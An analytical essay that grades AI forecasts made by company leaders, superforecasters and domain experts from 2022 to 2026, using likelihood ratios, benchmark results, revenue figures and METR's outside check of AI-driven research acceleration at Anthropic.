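| AI writes 90% of code | Amodei, March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed, unless he meant only some companies |
| AI agents join the workforce and change companies' output | Sam Altman, January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed for most companies; close for software |
| AI smarter than any human | Elon Musk, April 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic's revenue reaches $34.5 billion | Company projection, early 2025 | 2027 | Passed in 2026, on an annualised basis |
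| Anthropic's models are improving 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as before | Company documents, autumn 2026 | – | Outside estimate slightly higher |

Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (10 March 2025) that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He didn't specify whose code. The natural reading is code in general, and on that reading the forecast failed. If he meant code at companies like his own, only those companies have the figures, so outsiders can't check the forecast and should give him little credit for it.

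Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" take up jobs for the first time that year and "materially change the output of companies", in the wording given by Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). Strictly, a claim that something "may" happen can't be proved wrong. As a forecast of what would probably happen, it was wrong for most companies and a few months early for software, so it would have looked better with a deadline of spring 2026. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, called agents "slop". Two months later he was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*.

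Musk has the weakest record of the three. sia.ru's *Маск*, a Russian news report, dates his claim about AI surpassing any single human to April 2024 and adds that he had earlier expected AGI by 2029. Asked the following month how long AGI would take, he answered "Next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). Late in 2024 he was still predicting the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. By December 2025 AI could beat most people at many tests, but it was not "smarter than any human" in any ordinary sense.

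The only hit in AI Forecast Ledger is a forecast that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. The ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, who had bet Paul Christiano that this would happen by 2025. Neither man was running a lab, and Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, was the more doubtful of the two. Winning the bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky expected a gold, because he only had to think it more likely than Christiano did. Still, the XPT's superforecasters had not expected a gold until 2035.

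Insiders have sometimes underestimated figures that matter to investors. According to press reports in early 2025, Anthropic projected revenue of $34.5 billion for 2027. By September 2026, its revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's recent advances in mathematics. When Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

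### AI 2027 against its own pace

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, offers many more claims to grade because it gave dated forecasts for benchmarks, revenue and computing power. It was written outside the labs, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, used to be a researcher at OpenAI, and its timetable was close to what company leaders were saying. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) compared the forecasts with events and concluded in February 2026 that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At 100%, a month of real progress would match a month in the scenario.

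That average covers very different results:

- **Coding tests:** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted rise.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- **Valuation:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025, four months after the scenario's leading company.
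- **Time horizons:** The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the authors had meant to publish, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one they did publish, which contained an error.

Aggregating over individual predictions instead of categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this method a worse guide.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). At 75%, the world had covered about 12 months of the scenario in 16. But the group had also stopped grading the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where the scenario had done badly, so some of the improvement may come from that change. The scenario's worst error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen on the survey the group chose. It also wrongly predicted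 that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and was too optimistic about security at the leading companies.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its former pace, five months earlier than in the scenario. The speed-up from AI had been one of the scenario's weakest predictions in earlier gradings. Their own model, then less than three months old, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. All of the forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

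In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have trusted the wrong observations. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, whereas OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs in their own daily work. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. This evidence for scepticism also comes from insiders, who published it even though it made their products look less impressive.

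### What an outside check found

The November estimate of a 1.7-times speed-up came from the first detailed outside check of the information available inside a lab. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figure was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, and applying that share to the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

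Anthropic's public documents had come close to this. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the technical document released with Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier reported a speed-up of at least 1.5. The one for Haiku 5.5 reported 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders had expected less. METR's team hadn't anticipated substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

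Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that anyone who changed their forecast sharply after METR's report should have believed the companies months before. He has a point about the published measurements, which were specific and might one day be tested by an outsider. But Anthropic's staff also made far bolder claims. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because individual speedups don't translate into equal speedups for the whole company. Insiders gave figures of both 1.7 and 12, so outsiders could not have believed everything they said.

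METR's check has serious limits. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

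Insiders' incentives don't always favour exaggeration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's August report that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company has reason to sound advanced to investors, but less reason to declare that it has reached a level that calls for more precautions. An outsider who automatically discounted insiders' claims would have adjusted that report in the wrong direction.

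### What is a call to slow down worth?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. At face value, all four were arguing against their own commercial interest, which makes them more believable when they warn that very capable AI is close.

The leading labs have given up little so far by calling for a slowdown. Anthropic released new models on 28 September and 7 October, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, and some critics called the informal agreement a cartel. A joint slowdown would save each leading company the expense of racing the others. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it. OpenAI has delayed its flotation, now thought likely in 2027, citing the need to build safety frameworks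 but also regulation and the state of the economy, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

A likelihood ratio shows how much such behaviour should move a forecast. Suppose a superforecaster gives AGI within five years a 20% chance, then hears a chief executive predict it. She thinks there is a 95% chance he would say this if AGI were coming within five years, and an 80% chance if it were not, since the prediction helps him raise money either way. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. Her odds rise from 0.25 (20% against 80%) to about 0.30, a probability of 23%. The other rows of the table use the same method, and all the percentages are invented for illustration.

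| What the executive does | Chance if AGI is within five years | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Her new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts AGI within five years | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Declines to predict it | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Calls for the whole industry to slow down | 40% | 15% | 2.7 | 40% |
| Halts his own most profitable work for months | 30% | 6% | 5 | 56% |

A lab executive's prediction that AGI is near is weak evidence, because he would probably have made it whether or not it was true. His silence would be much stronger evidence, since he gives something up by not making the claim. For the same reason, forecasters have reason to take notice when insiders move their dates later. A long halt to profitable work is informative because few executives would order one without believing the danger was real. The pauses of 2026 were shorter and followed security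 incidents, so they deserve a lower likelihood ratio.

Agreement among many insiders is weaker evidence than it appears. If ten executives made the same prediction independently, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 5.6 and raise her estimate from 20% to 58%. If all ten held the same opinion for the same reasons, her estimate should rise only to about 23%. The right figure is somewhere in between, depending on how much of their evidence is independent.

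A forecaster should give more weight to an insider's claim if it is specific and outsiders can soon check it than if it is general, because a false claim would damage the insider's reputation. This holds only if people remember failed predictions. An insider who says every year that AGI will arrive next year is about as likely to say so whether or not it is true, so the forecaster should not change her forecast in response.

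### Does one discount fit everyone?

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were almost the only people who had been too optimistic, and only a little. By his rule of thumb, someone who assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". Todd has some interest in this verdict, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility and critics accused him of believing company hype. He also fitted the rule in hindsight, to a period when AI progress had sped up.

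The rule fits Altman's claim fairly well. He expected agents to matter within a year, which the rule extends to between one and three years, and they had started to matter to programmers by the end of the first year. The rule is harder to apply to Amodei's forecast about code, because nobody publishes a reliable worldwide figure for the share written by AI. For Musk, the rule gives a range that ends in 2029, so his claim could still fit.

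Insiders' claims about the economy should be discounted separately from their claims about AI progress. Hanania writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that insiders have clearly been right that AI would improve very fast, but he asks where the growth and job losses are. Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked part-time at Google, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger. A forecaster who applied the same discount to benchmark scores and job losses would have underestimated the scores and overestimated the job losses.

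How the discount grows over longer periods matters most for AGI. In January 2025, Amodei's date was 2026 or 2027, and the end of 2027 was 35 months away. If leaders are typically up to a year late, the adjusted date is as late as the end of 2028. If they typically take up to three times as long as they say, it is as late as the end of 2033. The record is too short to show which is right, because both fit promises made six months ahead.

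A forecaster who started from Amodei's date and distrusted insiders as much as their recent record supports would get only as far as the early 2030s. The LEAP superforecasters' median is 2047, which implies a wait seven or eight times as long as Amodei's. That multiple is more than twice the top of Todd's range. The superforecasters' target is also somewhat different, and they may expect the last stretch of work to be much harder than the part insiders have been forecasting.

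## Whose forecasts did events from 2022 to 2026 bear out?

Superforecasters have also made dozens of predictions about AI with deadlines since 2022, and some can now be graded. They underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of its ability, usually by more than the experts who answered the same questions. Their forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were more accurate.

### The XPT's first deadlines

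By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, compares the forecasts with what happened. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result, and how many times higher the experts' probability was.

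| Test | What it contains | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics contest problems with no answers to choose from | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-level performance at the contest for school pupils, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

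Neither group gave any of these outcomes an even chance. The experts gave them 24.6% on average, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The two groups' median forecasts of 2030 scores on three AI benchmarks had been nearly the same, so the superforecasters seem to have erred mainly by underestimating the chance of very fast progress.

Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a prediction platform, for MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks. A year later, the actual scores were far into the upper tail of the predictions. Steinhardt admits in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he had underestimated progress too, and he entered his own forecasts for the second year. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, his forecasts and the Metaculus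 crowd's were the best calibrated that year, while Hypermind's superforecasters still underestimated progress, and by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers had improved since the first year.

### What four surprises are worth

The four likelihood ratios in the table multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour. A reader who began with even odds on which group had the more accurate view of AI progress would end up about 98% confident that it was the experts.

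But the four results weren't independent. Better language models produced all of them, so anyone who had known in 2022 how good those models would become would have raised all four forecasts. If the questions were unrelated, the combined outcome would have had a 1 in 500 chance by the experts' figures and a 1 in 32,000 chance by the superforecasters', which makes independence implausible.

At the other extreme, the four questions count as a single piece of evidence. The ratio is then about 2.8, which is typical of the table, and the reader's confidence in the experts rises only from 50% to 74%. A reasonable middle position counts two developments: the general improvement of language models, and the later training in step-by-step reasoning that helped them with Olympiad problems. Two ratios of 2.8 multiply to about 8, which raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 89%.

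Even 89% may be too high, because the XPT had so few AI specialists that two or three with different views could have changed the figures noticeably.

### Hydrogen, carbon capture and the simple rules

Expecting slow change served superforecasters better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Both groups were far too optimistic, the experts more so on each question.

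Both results could come from the same habit of assuming that promising technologies usually arrive later than their specialists expect. That habit makes forecasters less accurate than the specialists on AI and more accurate on hydrogen, so judging it by only the AI questions or only the climate questions would be misleading.

Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. So superforecasters had no measurable advantage over specialists in the specialists' own fields, even on short-range questions.

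Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The result is therefore a poor guide to sudden changes, but it supports forecasters who extend trends over two or three years.

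### LEAP's forecasts beside the outcomes

LEAP began in June 2025, when everyone on the panel already knew about ChatGPT and its successors, but its forecasters still underestimated AI's progress on tests. A dash in the table means that the institute's written highlights don't give that group's median.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Public | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | – | 75% | 50% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
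| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | – | 14% | – | At least 33% |
| METR 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | – | 18% | 10% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | – | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

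FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23% of LEAP's experts gave a median forecast that AI would score 90% or more by 2030, the level that the researchers call saturation. AI passed that level more than four years early. Todd, a LEAP panellist, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. He reports that the score was already 40% at the end of 2025. The comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected errors in 42% of its problems in June 2026. Later models may have faced a test with fewer errors than panellists had in mind.

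The coding forecast failed faster. The median expert predicted that AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030 on the hard subset of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of problems from programming competitions. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. According to a note under its post, the subset held only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than earlier models had solved between them. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025. Both scores are far above the forecast for 2026, though the benchmark's problems change every quarter, so scores from different periods are hard to compare.

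Superforecasters disagreed with one another more than these medians show. A quarter of them expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard coding problems by 2030. Where superforecasters and experts differ, superforecasters usually expect less from AI, but not in every field. In LEAP's second wave, superforecasters forecast that AI-discovered drugs would account for 45% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while experts forecast 25%.

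The panel's error on METR's time horizon is still growing. The survey gave panellists a starting value of 1.5 hours, and METR had measured more than twice that before the survey closed. From there, the horizon would reach nearly five hours by the end of December if it doubled only once a year, and more than seven and a half if it doubled every six months. Both figures are above all three groups' medians. Todd had forecast six hours and considers himself on track.

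The revenue forecast was also too low. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion at the end of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that about six months early. In late September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI was near $70 billion. With Anthropic at about $65 billion, the total would be about $135 billion, 50% above the forecast.

The panel's forecast for working hours was too low because its baseline was too low. Most panellists expected AI to assist about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the true figure at 5.7%. But LEAP had shown them a starting value of 2%, from an early draft of a study whose later version implies about 4.1% for November 2024, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They expected the share to double, and it grew by roughly 40%. They therefore overestimated how fast use would spread, and the same growth forecast from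 the later baseline would have been too high. Growth of 26% a year from 5.7% would reach the experts' 18% by the end of 2030, so that forecast looks sensible so far.

### What forecasters with early dates got right

Another survey shows how well people who expected AGI soon did on similar questions. In its yearly forecasting survey, the AI Digest collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them recruited through social media and its newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with the outcomes.

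The AI Digest's respondents forecast 40% on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which human experts score 1, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They underestimated AI at computer-use tasks (a forecast of 60% against a result of 72.6%) and hacking competitions (62% against 82%), and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%). These errors are much smaller than LEAP's. LEAP's panel made its FrontierMath forecast months after the AI Digest's respondents did, yet most of the panel expected less than 32% at a date a full year later.

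Their forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, as in LEAP's question on working hours. The survey put starting revenue at $4.7 billion, but it was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even with the correct figure, their forecasts would have been well short, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and it grew 4.8 times. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

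Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 also forecast higher benchmark scores. Since 90% of the sample expected human-level machines by 2040, we can't infer much from this comparison about the accuracy of people with dates like 2047.

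### The mathematics that nobody expected

The largest surprise was in mathematics, for published researchers as much as for superforecasters. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey thought AI would not solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem until about 2054. The survey's example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions, one of them now solved, that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

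In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve one of these problems or substantially assist in solving it. Experts gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so the outcome can't show which group forecast better.

In their written reasons, low forecasters pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. That rate, 4% a year, implies about a 20% chance of another solution by the end of 2030. This equals the experts' median, but the comparison assumes that AI would have a part in any solution. Several low forecasters thought language models could recombine known techniques but not invent new concepts. High forecasters cited AI's recent contest results and a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within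 18 months. Low forecasters mostly ignored that statement or dismissed it as corporate talk.

In September 2026 OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, claimed to have settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Independent mathematicians have not formally validated the proof, and Todd expects that validation could take several years. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors, as The Next Web reported that month.

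If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, the researchers' median was 28 years too late. Even if it fails, the checked results show that AI can now settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer, which LEAP panelists with low forecasts had said current systems couldn't do. Some of those panelists may still score well on the 2027 question, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. If the question's resolution depends on the Clay institute's verdict, it will resolve as "no" even if the proof is correct.

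Todd had given the event a 7% chance by December 2027. He thinks he overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

### Where caution was right

Superforecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on growth and employment in the first few years. Todd, who thinks forecasters underrated almost everything else, agrees that they got this right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites studies of American employment that found small overall effects in 2025. In an August 2026 update to their study of payroll data, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen again found no widespread displacement, though employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

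Economic output is a little harder to interpret. The economist Jason Furman estimated that roughly half of American growth in the first half of 2025 came from the AI boom. That spending went largely into building data centres and buying equipment, so it reflects what investors expect AI to do rather than what it has done for the firms that use it.

This success is weak evidence for late AGI dates because few people predicted anything else. If forecasters with early dates gave a 90% chance to small economic effects by the end of 2026, and superforecasters gave 97%, seeing small effects would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.08. Small effects are strong evidence only against the views of the few people who expected mass unemployment or explosive growth by now.

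The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks models become more impressive at the pace that people with early AGI dates expect, but more useful at the pace that people with late dates expect. Firms' slow adoption and the tiny changes in employment fit his description, but AI revenue has grown faster than either camp forecast.

### Has AI matched the superforecasters?

Superforecasters also predicted when AI would outperform them at forecasting. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, scores AI systems and people on questions that have not yet resolved. Half of each round is *dataset questions*, which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half is *market questions*, taken from prediction platforms, such as whether a conflict will cause a given number of deaths. In a LEAP wave published in February 2026, the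 median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2033.

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment disputes the institute's description of these superforecasters as bullish. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Its quotations from the survey do show that many panellists gave an early date because they thought the test was easy for machines to win. One observed that so many systems enter that one will eventually come out ahead by chance. Another thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard".

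The simplest forecasting method again came closest. ForecastBench measures error on yes-or-no questions, and always answering 50% earns a score of 0.25. In October 2025 the best AI scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. AI's score was improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute's later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extended that trend and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027.

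In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named a system from the start-up Cassi AI as the best, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first time any named system had done so. The p-value for the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that an equally accurate system would show a gap this large 41% of the time by chance. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries it was about 0.15. These results don't prove that the AI systems are worse, and the institute says they fit parity better than superiority.

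Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions two years earlier, in July 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare those predictions with AI forecasts on different questions. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though the original Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment also complained that many market questions, such as which of two footballers would score more goals at the World Cup, need only a good database.

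Good Judgment's most serious charge is that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but didn't improve on it. Its superforecasters put the chance of a cut in September 2025 at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but beating a market that was already above 90% on one decision is very weak evidence of greater skill.

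*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analyses ForecastBench's market questions and finds that the superforecasters of 2024 had no proven advantage over the market either. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026, 442 did worse than the market price they saw, and none reliably did better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so.

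Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by running a live comparison. Each season, its best human forecasters, called Pros, answer the same new questions as its bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews the results up to May and casts doubt on earlier claims of parity, because most came from tests on questions whose answers were already known and might have leaked to the AI. It describes *AIA Forecaster* (2025) as the most careful of those claims. That system scored 0.108 on past questions, against the superforecasters' 0.111.

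The gap on live questions has since almost vanished. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December that a team of the ten best bots trailed the Pros by 20 points a question in spring 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 difference was well within chance, though the Pros still took the top four places among individual forecasters. An AI won the Metaculus Cup in September, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

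Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they were close, though by then he was working with an AI forecasting company. Doubts remain about harder questions, such as conditional forecasts, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialists still think AI is worse at these than top superforecasters.

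The superforecasters' date of 2028 is probably too late, but the question won't be settled until AI systems clearly beat the human median in a new round, which the institute has not yet run. Even so, the superforecasters were closer than the experts, who were closer than the public. The superforecasters also knew the most about forecasting, the work that AI was taking over in this question.

### From test scores to AGI dates

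On scored questions from 2021 to 2026, superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on difficult tests, and they repeated the mistake after seeing it once. A reader can safely adjust superforecasters' next forecast of a benchmark score upward.

It is much harder to say how the same correction applies to an AGI date. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm AGI by 2050, and the five AI experts who answered gave 46%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 33%. If the four surprises count as one, the weights become 26% and 74% and the forecast rises to 39%. If they count as four independent surprises, it rises to almost 46%. But both adjustments assume that whoever was right about exam scores is right about AGI, and the XPT results don't support that assumption, since participants' short-range accuracy had no clear link with their views of long-run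 risks.

People who expect the same benchmark results can also predict very different dates for AGI. Epoch AI notes that Ege Erdil, for example, has publicly argued that AGI is decades away because he thinks test scores are a poor measure of how close it is. Even a perfect FrontierMath score would be consistent with his view.

The superforecasters' AGI date can move by nearly two decades depending on which past forecast is used to judge it. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to take about five years to reach 75% on FrontierMath, and it took little more than one. If superforecasters are wrong by the same factor about AGI, it would arrive about four years after spring 2026, around 2030, instead of 21 years after. If their forecast is as good as the panel's forecast of AI use at work, their date of 2047 needs no correction. LEAP's AGI question doesn't closely resemble either of these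 questions.

Superforecasters had also seen most of these misses before they gave the 2047 date. The institute published the XPT results in September 2025, and GPT-5.2 beat the coding forecast months before LEAP's spring survey. A reader who moves 2047 earlier because of those results may be repeating a correction the superforecasters had already made. Most of the evidence that came too late for that survey is from the summer and autumn of 2026: the saturation of FrontierMath, the claimed Navier–Stokes proof and the $100 billion in revenue.

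## What should happen by 2030 if each side is right?

By the end of 2030, most of the dates that AI company leaders have given for AGI will have passed, but the superforecasters' median of 2047 will still be 17 years away. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, those leaders will have been wrong, but that won't show that 2047 is right. To judge between the two sides sooner, a reader needs smaller events that they predict differently.

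### When is an observation informative?

An outcome favours one side only if the two sides gave it different probabilities. Superforecasters and AI experts both told Karger and colleagues they expected US output to grow by about 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, so growth at that rate would not favour either group.

Jack Clark's forecast makes a better test. He gave about a 60% chance that an AI will have built its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Suppose that superforecasters would say 10%, and that a reader thinks the two views are equally likely to be right. Imagine 200 worlds, with Clark right in 100 and the superforecasters right in the other 100. The AI builds its successor in 60 of Clark's worlds and 10 of the superforecasters'. If this happens, 60 of the 70 worlds the reader could be in are Clark's, so her confidence in his view rises from 50% to 86%. If it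 doesn't, 40 of the 130 worlds she could be in are Clark's, so her confidence falls to 31%.

Success would raise her confidence in Clark's view by 36 points, and failure would lower it by only 19, because Clark himself allowed a 40% chance of failure. But she thinks failure is more likely, so the two possible shifts balance. They must balance, because if she expected the result to raise her confidence, she should already be more confident. If she had given Clark's view only a 20% chance at the start, success would raise that to 60% and failure would lower it to 10%.

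On average, the result moves a reader who starts at even odds by half the difference between the two probabilities, which is 25 points here. The XPT question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists would move her much less, even though the ratio between the forecasts is larger. The tournament's experts gave this a 9% chance by 2030, and superforecasters gave it 1%. If he does affirm it, her confidence in the experts rises to 90%, but she should give this only a 5% chance of happening. If he doesn't, her confidence falls to 48%. The average shift is four points.

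### Eight dated predictions

The table applies the same calculation to eight events. The "early view" is the forecast of a company leader or timelines specialist, except in the Bostrom row, where it comes from the XPT's experts. The last two columns show how confident a reader who started at 50% would be in the early view after each result. An asterisk marks a rough inference from related forecasts where nobody has published a figure.

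| Due | Event | Early view | Superforecasters | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 90%* (METR's trend) | 40%* (median year 2028, Forecasting Research Institute) | 69% | 14% |
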